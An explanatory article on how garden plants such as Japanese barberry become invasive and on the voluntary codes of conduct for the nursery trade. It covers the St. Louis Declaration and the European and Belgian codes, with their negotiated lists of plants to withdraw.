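# Invasive garden plants and the voluntary codes of the nursery trade

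## How garden plants become invasive

An invasive plant is one that people have carried beyond its natural range, where it now spreads unaided and does harm by displacing native species, altering soils or costing farmers and land managers money. Some invasive plants arrived by accident, in crop seed or in soil that ships carried as ballast. People introduced most of them deliberately, very often for decoration.

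An alien plant is one that people have brought, on purpose or by accident, outside its natural range. It becomes naturalised when it sustains itself in the wild, and invasive when it then spreads and does harm. These labels depend on the place, so black locust, a tree native to the Appalachian mountains, is invasive in California. A cultivated plant escapes when it spreads into the wild by seed, by fragments or in dumped garden waste. A pathway is the route by which a species reaches a new region, which here is the trade in ornamental plants. Propagule pressure is how many seeds, fragments or whole plants reach a place, and how often.

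Ecologists and officials disagree about how much spread or harm makes a plant invasive. Niemiera and Von Holle (2009) compare several definitions in *Invasive Plant Species and the Ornamental Horticulture Industry*. One that ecologists proposed in 2000 requires only spread, with offspring more than 100 metres from the parent planting in under 50 years for plants that spread by seed, or more than 6 metres in three years for plants that spread by roots or stems. The US government's definition requires actual or likely harm. This disagreement carries over into lists of invasive plants. When two researchers compared 113 such lists, they found that only a tenth used a scoring system that anyone could apply consistently, and two-thirds described environmental impact in vague terms.

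### Japanese barberry, from import to woodland

Japanese barberry (*Berberis thunbergii*) is a compact, spiny shrub, usually one to two metres tall, with leaves that redden in autumn and berries that can stay on the plant through winter. Nobody is sure when it reached North America. *Berberis thunbergii, Japanese barberry* (Zouhar 2008), a review for the US Forest Service, gives two dates from earlier authors, 1818 and about 1875, when the Arnold Arboretum in Boston received seed. According to the IUCN, the international conservation union, that seed came from the botanic garden in St Petersburg, to which the Russian botanist Carl Maximowicz had sent the plant from Japan in 1864. *The Introduction of Japanese Plants Into North America* (Del Tredici 2017) begins its history with the Perry expedition of 1854, which makes the 1818 date look doubtful.

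Japanese barberry became a convenient substitute in America for common barberry, which settlers from Europe had brought for hedges, dye and jam. Common barberry was the target of an eradication campaign because it harbours black stem rust, a fungal disease of wheat. Most cultivars (named varieties bred or selected for gardens) of the Japanese species resist the rust. Nurseries were promoting it by 1920, according to the Marblehead Conservancy's *Japanese barberry*. Trees and Shrubs Online's *Berberis thunbergii* records two later additions to the range. One was a purple-leaved form that arose at a nursery in Orléans around 1913 and was propagated vegetatively at first and later from seed. The other was an upright seed strain that an Ohio firm developed for hedges, which need a whole row of plants, each able to fruit.

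*The invasion ecology of Japanese barberry (Berberis thunbergii)* (Silander and Klepeis 1999, cited by Zouhar) reports that shrubs in Connecticut bore an average of 1,500 to 1,800 seeds each in good light and about 200 in deep shade. Of 525 first-year seedlings mapped in the study, 92% were beneath a barberry or within a metre of one, but several were 50 metres or more from the nearest adult, and the furthest was 80 metres away. Birds, including wild turkeys and grouse, account for much of the longer-distance spread, and observers around New York have found lone barberries in undisturbed forest several kilometres from any sizeable population. Established shrubs also spread by sending up shoots from underground stems and by rooting where their long branches touch the soil.

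Barberry has several advantages in woodland. It comes into leaf perhaps a month before the canopy closes and keeps its leaves after the trees have dropped most of theirs. Few established barberries die. The plant's nitrogen-rich litter rots quickly, making the soil less acidic and richer in nitrate, which barberry takes up better than most of the native plants tested alongside it. Researchers reproduced this change in a greenhouse by growing barberry in soil from uninvaded ground, which suggests that the soil did not simply differ beforehand. At Morristown, a historic park in New Jersey, surveys found only a few isolated barberries. About ten years later, ecologists described sites there where barberry dominated the shrub layer. One dense population in the park averaged nearly 17 stems per square metre.

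The distribution of Japanese barberry still reflects where it was once planted. In central Massachusetts the largest populations grow around the cellar holes of abandoned farmsteads. In the hills on the Connecticut border, surveyors found barberry in 62% of plots on former fields and 29% of plots on long-forested land. According to the National Park Service's *Species Spotlight Japanese Barberry*, the shrub is regarded as invasive in at least 30 states. It is less troublesome at the edges of its range. In Michigan it occurs only occasionally, and around one town in western Maine it had spread into the woods but did not appear to dominate them.

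### The supply chain

Other Japanese plants went through fewer hands. Del Tredici follows two collectors, George Rogers Hall and Thomas Hogg, who sent plants to a single nurseryman on Long Island, Samuel Parsons. Parsons propagated them and sold them to the public. The process took more than twenty years and brought the United States the Japanese maple and the kousa dogwood, but also the invasive kudzu, oriental bittersweet and Japanese honeysuckle.

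The modern chain has more links. *Integrating invasive species policies across ornamental horticulture supply chains* (Hulme, Brundu and colleagues, 2017) describes them. Importers bring in new plants and seed. Breeders and propagation nurseries select and multiply them, and growers raise the young stock to a saleable size. Wholesalers supply landscaping firms and shops, which range from specialist nurseries to garden centres and hardware stores. Private gardeners buy most of the plants, and councils, highway authorities and businesses buy the rest. One organisation may fill several of these roles. For example, about a third of the world's botanic gardens sell plants to the public, according to a global database used in *The changing role of ornamental horticulture in alien plant invasions* (van Kleunen, Essl and colleagues, 2018).

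Mail order and the internet let sellers skip several links in the supply chain. Niemiera and Von Holle cite an online directory that listed 6,257 mail-order garden businesses in 2008, most of them with a website. They also describe the American trade as fragmented, with many small firms that belong to no trade association. Alien plants make up as much as 80% of the stock in US nurseries, according to one of the estimates that Hulme and colleagues collect.

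World exports of live plants and bulbs were worth $13 billion in 2022, and exports of cut flowers and foliage another $10 billion, according to Hinsley, Hughes and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding the environmental and social risks from the international trade*. In the mid-2010s, annual sales of nursery stock were about $4.3 billion in the United States and $1.1 billion in the United Kingdom, according to official figures quoted by Hulme and colleagues.

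### Why good garden plants make good invaders

According to Columbia University's *Introduced Species Summary Project*, typical sales copy for barberry promises a rugged shrub with no serious pests, "shade and drought tolerant, deer resistant". These qualities appeal to gardeners because they save trouble, but they also keep the plant alive in woodland. At one invaded site in New Jersey, deer had eaten most of the other shrubs and left the barberry.

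Several traits that gardeners and nurseries favour are also linked to naturalisation or invasion. Van Kleunen and colleagues point out that horticultural awards go to plants that perform well in many gardens and climates, grow easily and resist pests, and that award winners are prone to becoming invasive. In Germany, gardeners plant hardier species more often, and these species are also more likely to naturalise. Nurseries favour plants that propagate readily, grow fast and flower early or for a long time, because such plants are cheaper to raise or can stay on sale for longer. Research on wild populations also links quick seedling emergence, fast growth and long flowering to naturalisation or invasion. Cactus growers, however, tend to prize slow-growing species, and some orchid collectors pay extra for rare plants that are probably hard to keep alive, traits that make invasion less likely.

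Dawes, Bufford and Hulme (2025), in *Historical frequency of plants in nursery catalogues predicts likelihood of naturalization*, matched 956 ornamental species from New Zealand catalogues of the 1860s to the 1990s with their later histories. Naturalised species were taller than the others, came from plant families that naturalise readily elsewhere, and had appeared in more catalogues. Cold hardiness and shade tolerance, which gardeners value, did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study's model was poor at predicting which naturalised species would become invasive. The garden-trait argument therefore explains fairly well how plants escape cultivation, but much less well which of them go on to do damage.

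### What share of invaders came from gardens

Published estimates of the share of invasive plants that were introduced as ornamentals range from about a third to more than four-fifths. They vary in large part because researchers started with different lists and counted different plants as ornamental.

The best-known global figure is that roughly 60% of the world's worst invasive plants were first planted as ornamentals. Dawes and colleagues give this figure and cite Hulme and colleagues, who chart the ornamental share by region among 450 species from a 2003 compilation by the botanist Ewald Weber. The 60% therefore describes a selection of prominent invaders, and the share among all alien plants that have spread anywhere could well be different.

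The highest figures for the United States are for woody plants, and they go back to the botanist Sarah Reichard. Culley (2020), in *The role of public gardens as sentinels of plant invasion*, credits Reichard's 1994 work with the finding that 82% of 235 woody species escaping cultivation had been used in landscaping. Conser, Seebacher and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of a Plant Risk Evaluation (PRE) Tool*, which Reichard co-authored, repeat the 82% but call the plants invasive and horticultural in origin. Niemiera and Von Holle give 85% of the same number of species, from a 1997 publication. The gap between the two percentages is only seven species. The difference in wording matters more, because a plant used in landscaping may not have entered the country for that purpose, and an escaped plant may not be invasive. Woody plants also probably give a higher figure than plants in general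 would, since trees and shrubs probably arrive as stray seed in cargo less often than small annual weeds do.

The range of 34% to 83%, which covers both herbaceous and woody plants, comes from a 2003 study by Carl Bell and colleagues. They calculated the horticultural share of each list from six non-governmental organisations. The range runs from the lowest share to the highest and is not a margin of error around one national figure. In a 1996 count, half of 300 invasive species in the United States outside Hawaii had been introduced for horticulture. In Florida, at least 47% of the harmful plants were ornamental introductions, and botanists suspect the same of another 27%.

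The usual estimate for Europe is that 80% of invasive alien plants were introduced as ornamentals. It appears in a notice by the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO, 2009), which cites no study for it. EPPO was then drafting a code of conduct for horticulture and used the figure to explain why the code was urgent. The figure may be right, but it deserves less weight than a count that others can check.

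The share of China's invasive plants attributed to ornamental introductions depends on which plants are counted. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Ecological Risks and Invasive Potential of Introduced Ornamental Plants in China*, report 403 invasive plants, of which people introduced 238 on purpose, 139 of them as ornamentals. Ornamentals therefore make up 34% of all the invasive plants and 58% of the deliberate introductions, though the paper later presents the 58% as a share of all invasive plants. The other 165 species, which have no record of deliberate introduction, outnumber the ornamentals. Lehan, Murphy and colleagues (2013), in *Accidental introductions are an important source of invasive plants*, make a related criticism of American research, most of which had focused on the ornamental trade.

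Van Kleunen and colleagues found that at least 75% of the more than 13,000 plant species that have naturalised somewhere in the world are grown in domestic gardens, compared with about 21% of all known plant species (70,108 of 337,137). Garden plants are therefore heavily over-represented among naturalised species, but this does not prove that each one escaped from a garden. People have introduced black locust, for example, as an ornamental, but also for timber, to provide nectar for bees and to hold soil in place.

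Ornamental planting is the largest deliberate route of introduction in most places where anyone has counted. For whole floras, the counts support a share of a third to a half better than they support 80%.

### How few garden plants invade

Nurseries can fairly say that almost everything they sell stays where customers plant it. Conser and colleagues estimate that the trade has brought more than 50,000 ornamental species to the United States, of which between 0.1% and 1%, or roughly 50 to 500 species, have become invasive.

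A rough calculation suggests that the true figure is towards the top of that range. *Where have all the flowers gone*, a review of the decline of native plants in North America, cites an analysis that found 755 invasive plant species in the continental United States. If between 34% and 83% of them came from horticulture, that is about 257 to 627 species, or 0.5% to 1.25% of 50,000. The calculation combines lists that used different definitions, so it can only give an order of magnitude.

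Another way to estimate the number is the "tens rule" of the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter, under which about one imported species in ten appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of the established becomes a pest. Niemiera and Von Holle applied it to the 38,779 species in an online database of garden plants and got roughly 3,800 escapes, 380 established species and 38 pests. But Williamson and Fitter used "one in ten" to mean anything from one in five to one in twenty. That range compounds over three steps, so the same 38,779 species could yield anywhere from 5 pests to about 310. The rule also doesn't account for nurseries that sell the same plant year after year in every part of a country.

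Rates look much higher when researchers count naturalised plants and include only species that nurseries sold for local gardens. *Explaining naturalization and invasiveness* covers 684 outdoor ornamentals from nursery catalogues of nineteenth-century Québec, of which 188, or 27%, have naturalised. In the New Zealand sample of 956 species, 35% had naturalised and 178 were officially listed as environmental weeds, but Dawes and colleagues built the sample around genera containing known weeds, which inflates both figures. These results are compatible with the 1% figure because most naturalised plants do no great harm, and a worldwide database includes many species that could not survive a Québec winter.

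The trade's problem is therefore a few hundred species among tens of thousands. Weed risk assessment, a scored questionnaire about a plant's likely behaviour, is meant to identify them before they go on sale. Their number may grow, because a woody plant can take more than 100 years after its arrival to start spreading rapidly, and propagule pressure builds for as long as nurseries keep selling it. In Florida, 70% of the plants sold for 30 years or more have naturalised, according to the US Agricultural Research Service. Barberry had been in American gardens for about a century before people began to regard it as a problem in the 1970s.

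## The case for self-regulation and the St. Louis Declaration

If only a few hundred garden plants cause the damage, nurseries could drop those and keep almost everything else in stock. Supporters of self-regulation think the trade can do this by agreement, without waiting for a law. They rely on voluntary codes, which are sets of practices that businesses can choose to adopt and face no legal penalty for breaking. The best-known American example is the St. Louis Declaration, which nursery owners, botanists and officials drafted at a workshop in December 2001 and issued in 2002.

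### How the workshop came about

The American nursery trade was at first unwilling to discuss invasive plants. Snow (2002), in *Working with the Horticultural Industry to Limit Invasive Species Introductions*, describes the experience of Sarah Reichard, the botanist behind the 82% figure for escaped woody plants. In the late 1980s Reichard was collecting seed in South America for an arboretum and wondered whether any of it might cause trouble at home. She found no procedure for checking, so she built one from the traits of woody plants that had been in the country long enough to show how they behaved. She recalled that when she took the idea to the nurserymen's association in 1993, "they nearly hung up on me". In 1997 the association called her back to ask what it could do.

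Snow says the change came about because Reichard had been writing for trade magazines as well as for scientists, and because imported pests had begun to threaten the nurseries' own stock. The Asian longhorned beetle, which attacks broadleaf trees, turned up in the United States in 1996.

One nursery had tried screening before the workshop met. Dan Hinkley, then the owner of Heronswood, a small but famous nursery in Washington State, used Reichard's questions to screen his woody plants. He pulled 15 from the catalogue for further evaluation and marked another 180 as possible invaders in some parts of the country, leaving the choice to the customer. He said a few customers congratulated him and about as many were puzzled or angry. Reichard would have preferred stronger regulation, but she promoted voluntary screening as something businesses could do in the meantime.

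The Missouri Botanical Garden hosted the three-day workshop and convened it jointly with the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew. Missouri Botanical Garden's *The Workshop on Linking Ecology and Horticulture to Prevent Plant Invasions* (2001) lists 54 participants, about ten of them from nurseries or nursery associations. This group included Craig Regelbrugge of the American Nursery and Landscape Association, the national trade body, and representatives of its counterparts in Britain and Australia. Most of the others were botanists, botanic garden staff, officials, landscape architects and members of garden clubs. Nobody on the list represented the chain stores that also sell plants. The American trade body, the National Science Foundation and the campaign group Environmental Defense helped sponsor the meeting.

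Participants discussed how the trade saw the problem and how Australia, South Africa and Britain had responded to it. They then produced draft codes, dated February 2002, which went to professional societies for endorsement. A revised nursery code with one important change followed in April, and a second workshop met in Chicago later that year.

### What the Declaration contains

The Declaration opens with findings that both sides could accept. People now move plants around the world on an unprecedented scale, and modern farming and gardening depend on this movement. A small proportion of introduced species become invasive. A species may invade one region but not another, and the harm may appear long after the introduction and far from the site.

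Six principles follow, which the participants nicknamed the "St. Louis Six". The sixth, which bears most directly on self-regulation, recommends using every available tool, including "appropriate regulation". It describes codes of conduct as an essential first step that would encourage initiative, spread information and keep down the cost of regulating. The organisers added that government might have to regulate if codes and education proved insufficient.

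The second part consists of five codes, one for each group that affects which plants people buy and grow. Landscape architects would stop specifying plants that are invasive in their region. Gardeners would ask only for non-invasive plants, remove invasive ones from their own land and stop swapping them with friends. Government agencies would require a risk assessment for any plant introduction they led or paid for. Botanic gardens, whose code was worded more gently, would "consider" removing invasive species from their collections, explain any they kept to visitors, and leave known invaders out of their seed exchanges except for genuine research.

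Only the government code has a provision for finding out whether the codes worked. Under it, agencies should provide a forum for evaluating the codes regularly, but it sets no date or measure of success.

### The nursery code, clause by clause

A nursery joined by filling in a form. Missouri Botanical Garden's *Voluntary Codes of Conduct For Nursery Professionals* (2002) prints the six clauses with a blank space under each. According to *Using the Codes*, from The Nature Conservancy, the conservation charity that ran the sign-up, the business wrote at least one statement of what it would do under each clause, went over the form with a coordinator, sent in a copy and began on 1 January 2006. A completed sample, also called *Voluntary Codes of Conduct For Nursery Professionals*, suggested answers. A nursery's commitments therefore depended largely on what it wrote in the blanks.

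Under Clause 1, a nursery assesses the invasive potential of any species new to North America before marketing it, or gets an expert to do so, using the plant's traits and its record elsewhere. In the sample form, the business promises to check each new plant against the local list of invaders and to sell nothing that has not gone through a weed risk assessment. The second promise is more useful than the first, since a plant that has just reached the continent will seldom be on a local list. An outsider could run the same assessment but could not tell whether the nursery had done so, because the clause does not require it to publish the result. The clause also does not apply to species already in the country, so a nursery could launch a new cultivar of Japanese barberry without assessing it.

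Under clause 2, nurseries work with regional experts and other interested parties to decide which plants are invasive or will become so, and which plants could replace them. For most nurseries this would mean joining the local invasive plant network and sending somebody to its meetings. Minutes could confirm that a nursery attended, but would be less useful for telling whether it had helped to settle the list or delayed it.

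Clause 3 covers developing and promoting alternatives, which shops and breeders do in different ways. A shop can order harmless plants and advertise them, which anyone can verify from its catalogue. A breeder can try to produce a sterile form of a popular invasive plant. The hibiscus 'Diana', for example, has three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two and sets very little fruit. Outsiders would need growing trials to check a claim of sterility. Niemiera and Von Holle want extensive research into how stable the sterility is before breeders release such plants as non-invasive.

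Clause 4, the only one that removes plants from sale, is the one that changed between February and April 2002. The February draft required nurseries to "phase out existing stocks of invasive species in your region". The revised clause applies only "where agreement has been reached" among nursery associations, government, academics and conservation organisations. The species they all agree on make up a consensus list. A Connecticut nursery that accepted the evidence on barberry would have had to stop selling it under the February wording, but under the April wording it could wait until the nursery associations agreed. The revision in effect gave the trade a veto over each plant.

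The change is defensible because published lists of invasive plants used such inconsistent criteria that a nursery could fairly ask which one to follow. A list that its own association had accepted would settle the question. But the sample form loosened the clause further. It had room for five plants, which the business would choose from its own stock and phase out within one buying season. Neighbouring nurseries did not have to choose the same ones. The form recommended plants whose removal would do most to reduce the threat of invasion, but also plants that "will not be a burden to your business". A nursery could therefore comply by dropping five species that sold poorly.

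Clause 4 is nevertheless the easiest to check, because a shopper can see whether a named plant is on sale. But the shopper has to know which plants the nursery named. The Nature Conservancy promised to post the names of participating businesses online, but did not promise to post their plant lists.

Clause 5 commits nurseries to obey import and quarantine law. They had to do so anyway, and government inspectors were already there to check.

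Clause 6 asks nurseries to steer customers towards non-invasive plants and to encourage garden writers to promote them. A nursery might put up a display, write for the local paper or advertise alternatives. A visitor can see all of these, but not the advice that staff give at the till.

The Nature Conservancy planned to track progress by surveying each business a few times a year. The published steps include no inspections and no penalty for a nursery that broke its commitments. In *Horticultural Invasives Prevention* (2014), Regelbrugge, who had attended the workshop, describes a stricter certification scheme for pests and diseases that the industry was preparing to pilot with government. It required a written plan, records showing that the nursery was following it, and audits of those records.

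### Why the trade might police itself

Burt, Muir and colleagues (2007) argue in *Preventing horticultural introductions of invasive plants* that most of what nurseries sell is decorative, so an equally attractive plant can replace an invasive one. Reichard's slides *The Five Stages of Grief* (posted in 2017) report a small test of this in Washington State. In 2004 a group that included the state nursery association picked five invasive species and asked key nurseries to stop selling them and to promote alternatives. After adjusting for overall nursery sales, sales of butterfly bush fell from 245 in 2004 to 68 in 2005, while sales of the alternatives rose from 1,108 to 1,252. Of the customers who asked for one of the five species, 62% bought the alternative and 23% bought the invasive plant anyway.

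The result is encouraging, but *Act Against Invasives Expanding to Nurseries* (2007), a briefing from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that the pilot involved only five nurseries, and Reichard gives no figures for nurseries outside it. The argument holds more widely only if the substitute does the same job at a similar price, growers have enough of it, and it is not invasive itself. These conditions are hardest to meet for the bestsellers. Florida growers agreed to give up 45 plants but kept 14 that were worth an estimated $59 million and 800 jobs to the state.

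Supporters also expect customers to reward good behaviour. Nurseries deal directly with the public, and Burt and colleagues suggest that this makes an environmentally responsible image valuable to them. Snow reports that 92% of gardeners surveyed by Reichard said they would not buy a plant if they knew it was invasive. But survey answers are a weak guide to what people buy, as the 23% in Washington and Hinkley's angry customers suggest. Customers also can't reward nurseries for following the code unless they can tell them from those that have merely signed it, and the St. Louis scheme gave them little information to do so. Hulme (2017), in *Integrating policies to curb ornamental plant invasions*, concludes that the lack of independent evaluation and public disclosure discourages consumers from turning away from invasive plants. The argument is also weaker for wholesale growers, who decide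 what to propagate but seldom deal directly with gardeners.

Fear of legislation is another motive. Burt and colleagues presume that a credible threat of tighter import rules pushes the trade to act first, and the federal government was revising those rules in the 2000s. But an import rule gives a nursery little reason to drop a plant that growers have propagated in the United States for a century. To have that effect, the threat must be a ban on sales that is likely enough for owners to plan around.

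Even a credible threat of legislation puts more pressure on the trade as a whole than on any one nursery. If the code heads off a law, every nursery benefits, including one that kept selling barberry while its neighbours stopped. This free rider bears none of the cost and may also pick up its neighbours' customers. In a survey of members of the national trade association, done for an undergraduate thesis in 2000 and cited by Niemiera and Von Holle, 64% said they would definitely remove invasive plants from their stock and another 29% said they might. But nursery owners were aware of the free-rider problem, and about a third said they would stop only if they knew that other businesses had stopped. Self-regulation therefore needs enough nurseries to stop first, and some way for the rest to see that they have. In the same survey, 68% favoured government screening of new plants, so avoiding all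 regulation cannot have been the main aim of most members.

Growers should also know their plants, since they see which ones seed themselves around the nursery and which need constant attention. The ecologist Richard Mack, whose proposals Niemiera and Von Holle summarise, wanted nurseries to serve as test sites, identifying plants that could reproduce with little or no cultivation and reporting those that regularly escaped. Few ecologists could gather such useful information on the same scale. It would not be enough by itself, because a plant can behave differently in a garden than in a wood. Reichard describes the typical response of a grower in denial, who says that the plant barely grows in his garden and never seeds there, which may well be true. Many woody invaders also start slowly, so a grower could watch one for an entire career and see nothing alarming. When Burt and colleagues asked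 nursery staff what kept them from taking preventive measures, the most common answer was a lack of information.

The remaining argument is that voluntary agreement is quicker and cheaper than law. The Declaration's sixth principle makes the point about cost. The Nature Conservancy's *Encourage Better Business Practices* suggested that nurseries working with scientists could "swiftly" take invasive plants off the shelf and replace them. A code can also match the region where a plant does harm, as the nursery owners in the 2000 survey wanted, whereas a state law applies only within the state.

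The Washington pilot fits this picture, with an initial budget of $30,000 and a nine-month timetable. California's programme fits it less well, because it began in the summer of 2003 and by 2006–07 was costing $160,000 a year. Negotiation is quick when a few willing people have to agree on a few plants, but it slows down when the plants are valuable or the parties disagree about the evidence. Somebody then has to persuade each nursery to join, and so many small American nurseries were outside any trade association that no single body could sign for them all. A law covers every seller from the day it takes effect, although some may not obey it.

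The argument from substitutes seems the strongest of these, because it rests on a feature of the plants being sold and at least some sales figures support it. The arguments from green image and the threat of regulation both depend on someone being able to see what individual nurseries do, and the code was weakest on this point.

### Endorsements and later verdicts

Burt and colleagues report that some 42 bodies, including many national nursery trade organisations, had endorsed the codes by 2006. Botanic gardens were among the first. The American Public Gardens Association endorsed them in February 2002, according to its *Invasive Plant Species Voluntary Codes of Conduct for Botanic Gardens & Arboreta* (2002). Endorsing the codes took little effort, as the project's web page, the Center for Plant Conservation's *Saint Louis Declaration*, invited visitors to submit an endorsement.

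An association that endorsed the codes approved the text and lent its name to it, but did not bind its members. A nursery committed itself only by completing its own form, and only to what it wrote there. The total of 42 therefore measures support among organisations and is a poor guide to uptake, the share of businesses that know of, sign or say they follow a code. In a 2005 survey of nurseries in the San Francisco Bay Area, only 7% of respondents had heard of the codes. Burt and colleagues warn that voluntary programmes can reassure an industry and the public without bringing about the promised change, and a long list of endorsements could easily have that effect.

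Spending is a better sign of commitment. In 2005 the research arm of the American Nursery and Landscape Association gave 15% of its $220,000 research budget to work on invasive plants, according to Niemiera and Von Holle. That comes to $33,000, about the same as the initial budget of the Washington pilot.

According to EPPO's *Voluntary codes of conduct in the USA* (2007), the organisers planned to have a core group of well-known firms test the codes for three years, and hoped that a majority of American horticultural firms would take part within ten. Reichard (2004) wrote in *Conflicting Values and Common Goals* that most of the groups were finding the codes hard to implement, though work was still progressing. Three years later, SEJ reported that smaller nurseries in particular lacked the money or expertise to take the necessary steps.

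Regelbrugge gave the trade's view of the codes in 2014, as senior vice president of AmericanHort, the successor to the national association. According to his slides, the codes had "generated and guided much discussion and debate", and both regulatory and voluntary approaches had taken shape in many places. Consensus on a tool for assessing plants was still "a work in progress", more than twelve years after the workshop. He also pointed to the recession, which had helped cut sales of trees and shrubs by 20–25% between 2007 and 2012 and driven some firms out of business. By then he was putting his hopes in screening plants before they reach the market, which he called the "Holy Grail". His review mentions no plant that nurseries withdrew because of the codes and does not give the number of participating firms.

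Reichard's claims for voluntary schemes were similarly modest. In her slides, she credits them with educating people, giving nurseries a sense of ownership and building trust between horticulturists and ecologists, and adds that they "may reduce sales of invasive species". Botanic gardens have kept their part of the Declaration in use the longest. In November 2025, Public Gardens as Sentinels against Invasive Plants (2025), a network of American and Canadian gardens, issued guidelines that were still intended to advance the botanic gardens' code of February 2002.

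## The European codes and how their plant lists were negotiated

The St. Louis drafters let each American nursery choose which plants to stop selling. In several European countries, the trade and the authorities instead negotiated lists, which show fairly precisely what sellers were willing to give up.

Most of these agreements are modelled on the *Code of conduct on horticulture and invasive alien plants* (2008). Vernon Heywood, a botanist and an editor of *Flora Europaea*, wrote it with Sarah Brunel for EPPO and the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental body separate from the European Union. They submitted it that year to the standing committee of the Bern Convention, the Council's treaty on wildlife and natural habitats.

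### The Heywood and Brunel code

The code has no legal force. The Council of Europe's 2011 edition of the *Code of conduct* carries a notice that the opinions in it are the authors' own and may not be official policy. Heywood and Brunel expected the code to work alongside any national laws, and addressed it to governments, importers, nurseries, garden centres, aquarium dealers, landscape architects and parks departments. They left out botanic gardens, which had their own codes.

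Most of the twelve recommendations resemble the St. Louis clauses. Sellers should find out which plants are invasive in their area, offer substitutes, label their stock properly and dispose of plant waste safely. Others are new. Parks departments should keep invasive plants out of large public plantings, and sellers should make sure they know exactly what they are growing, because a misleading name can hide an invasive plant. Some nurseries sold a dwarf form of the arum lily, which is invasive in Western Australia, under a name that made it look like a different species, so a seller who checked that name against a list of invaders would have found nothing.

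Substitutes were also viewed warily. Growers in the south of France had promoted a supposedly sterile hybrid, *Buddleja* 'Lochinch', in place of the invasive butterfly bush, until one of them reported that it seeded abundantly in his nursery.

Heywood and Brunel reprinted the St. Louis codes in an appendix and took their case for self-regulation from Burt and colleagues. They also kept the consensus list, with two changes. Once it is clear which plants are a threat, nurseries should agree to destroy their stocks and stop selling them, which is stricter than the American phase-out. But sellers who will not do this should "at least" give advice on use and disposal. The Belgian, Dutch and British codes all have a similar fallback, which covers the plants that matter most to the trade.

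The European authors were more ambitious than the Americans about proof of compliance. They suggested an international standard, national bodies to certify businesses that met it, and a symbol for plant labels and letterheads. The Belgian, Dutch and British codes include no certification.

Negotiated lists could also fail. In 1999 the Australian government and the national nursery association drafted a strategy under which the trade would voluntarily withdraw 52 garden plants. The attempt failed, largely because nursery associations in some states did not support it. Heywood and Brunel concluded from this that organisers must secure participation, and they kept to the voluntary approach.

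Their working example came from Picardy in northern France, where a botanical conservation centre had persuaded plant retailers to sign a charter with two lists. Retailers had six months to withdraw the plants on one list, which included Japanese knotweed, giant hogweed and floating pennywort. They could keep selling the 11 plants on the other list, among them butterfly bush and black locust, with a label.

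In June 2011 EPPO and its partners surveyed governments and others about the code, including plant protection bodies in 50 countries. EPPO's *Results of the survey on the implementation of the Code of conduct* (2011) records 33 replies from 22 countries, with national codes under way or planned in 12 of them. Many of those 12 were combining a code with legislation. Countries already working on a code were probably the most likely to answer.

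### Belgium's five measures

The Belgian code came out of AlterIAS, a communication project based at the University of Liège that ran from 2010 to 2013. According to EPPO's *Belgium* (2011), the European Commission and the Belgian authorities funded the project with about €1 million, and the organisers planned to spend some €315,600 of it on preparing, introducing and promoting the code. That is roughly ten times the initial budget of the Washington pilot.

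Halford, Mathys and colleagues (2011), in *The Code of Conduct on invasive plants in Belgium*, set out five measures that a business, or "partner", accepts when it joins:

1. It keeps up with the national list of invasive plants and makes sure of the identity of what it grows.
2. It stops ordering, producing, selling or planting the 28 species on the consensus list, including all their cultivars.
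3. It gives customers information about invasive plants, including a warning about 29 other species that it may still sell.
4. It stocks and promotes alternatives that are not invasive.
5. It reports plants that look like future invaders to scientists.

The second measure has two exceptions. A partner may sell the stock it held when it joined, as long as it does so quickly and doesn't reorder, and it may continue to export the plants. A partner that publishes a catalogue should, where possible, keep the name of each withdrawn plant in it, crossed out, with a note that the plant is invasive in Belgium. This is a good idea because outsiders can check that it has been done and customers learn which plants are invasive.

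The fifth measure is close to Richard Mack's proposal that nurseries should report plants that escape. The code includes a reporting form with questions about whether the plant regrows from garden waste, has turned up in natural habitats or needs much care in cultivation. A grower who fills it in may lose the chance to sell the plant.

### Signing up, leaving and being checked

Each business joins individually by returning a form, on which a signature is optional, and registering on the project's website. A trade federation can also subscribe, but it promises only to promote the code and invite its members to join individually. These terms are clearer than those of the St. Louis endorsements, but the number of partners still doesn't show how many nurseries joined. Town councils could join as plant users, and according to the Federal Public Service Health's *What is this code of conduct?*,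 conservation groups and nature parks could join to promote the code locally.

A partner can resign on the website at any time, without giving a reason, and then loses the right to use the logo and posters. The two sentences of Article 5, headed "Monitoring", make each partner responsible for keeping its own promises and offer help from the AlterIAS team while the project lasts. The code has no inspections, complaints procedure or means of expelling partners, so a garden centre that kept selling Japanese knotweed after signing could continue to display the poster.

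The AlterIAS team planned to track the number of partners and the number of invasive plants in catalogues, which could show whether the trade as a whole was changing.

Mathieu Halford, who coordinated the project, had reasons for this lenient approach. In a Université de Liège article on the preference for voluntary commitment over sanctions, he describes the horticultural sector as open to this kind of arrangement. According to the article, the aim was not to blame the sector for bad practice. The organisers also needed recruits, so they could not easily threaten members with inspections. About eight months after the launch, Heemers, who co-wrote the code, urged readers of a Belgian trade magazine to stop putting off their registration, because the code's survival depended on the sector's participation.

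### How the consensus list was made

The negotiators started from a scientific assessment by the Belgian Forum on Invasive Species, which had scored alien plants for environmental impact and sorted them into a black list for the most harmful, a watch list and an alarm list. The organisers did not expect the trade to accept an immediate end to sales of all 57 invasive plants under discussion. Between November 2010 and May 2011 they held round tables with two groups, one of growers and sellers and the other of users such as landscape architects and managers of public parks. A plant went on the consensus list only if everyone consulted agreed.

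They agreed on 28 plants, about 70% of the black list and 30% of the watch list, according to EPPO. If those two lists account for all 57 plants, then based on these percentages the black list would have had about 27 species, and roughly eight of them would have stayed on sale.

EPPO reports that the trade's willingness to give up a plant was directly linked to its economic value, and that the parties could not agree to include any plant of high economic importance. In the code itself, Halford and colleagues describe the consensus list as a restricted number of species "with a low or medium economic value", most of them highly invasive. Growers also saw little harm in plants that invade only very specific habitats and objected to listing them, which may be why *Rosa rugosa*, a rose that overruns coastal dunes, stayed on sale.

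The consensus list includes Japanese knotweed, giant hogweed, Himalayan balsam, tree of heaven, two goldenrods and eight aquatic plants. The 29 species that partners may still sell include cherry laurel, butterfly bush, *Rhododendron ponticum*, black locust, Virginia creeper and red oak. Cherry laurel is a standard hedging plant in western Europe. *Rhododendron ponticum* covers 52,000 hectares in Britain, more than half of it in nature reserves, according to the Council of Europe edition. In 2001 British landowners who answered a survey spent £670,924 to control it on 1,275 hectares, or about £526 a hectare.

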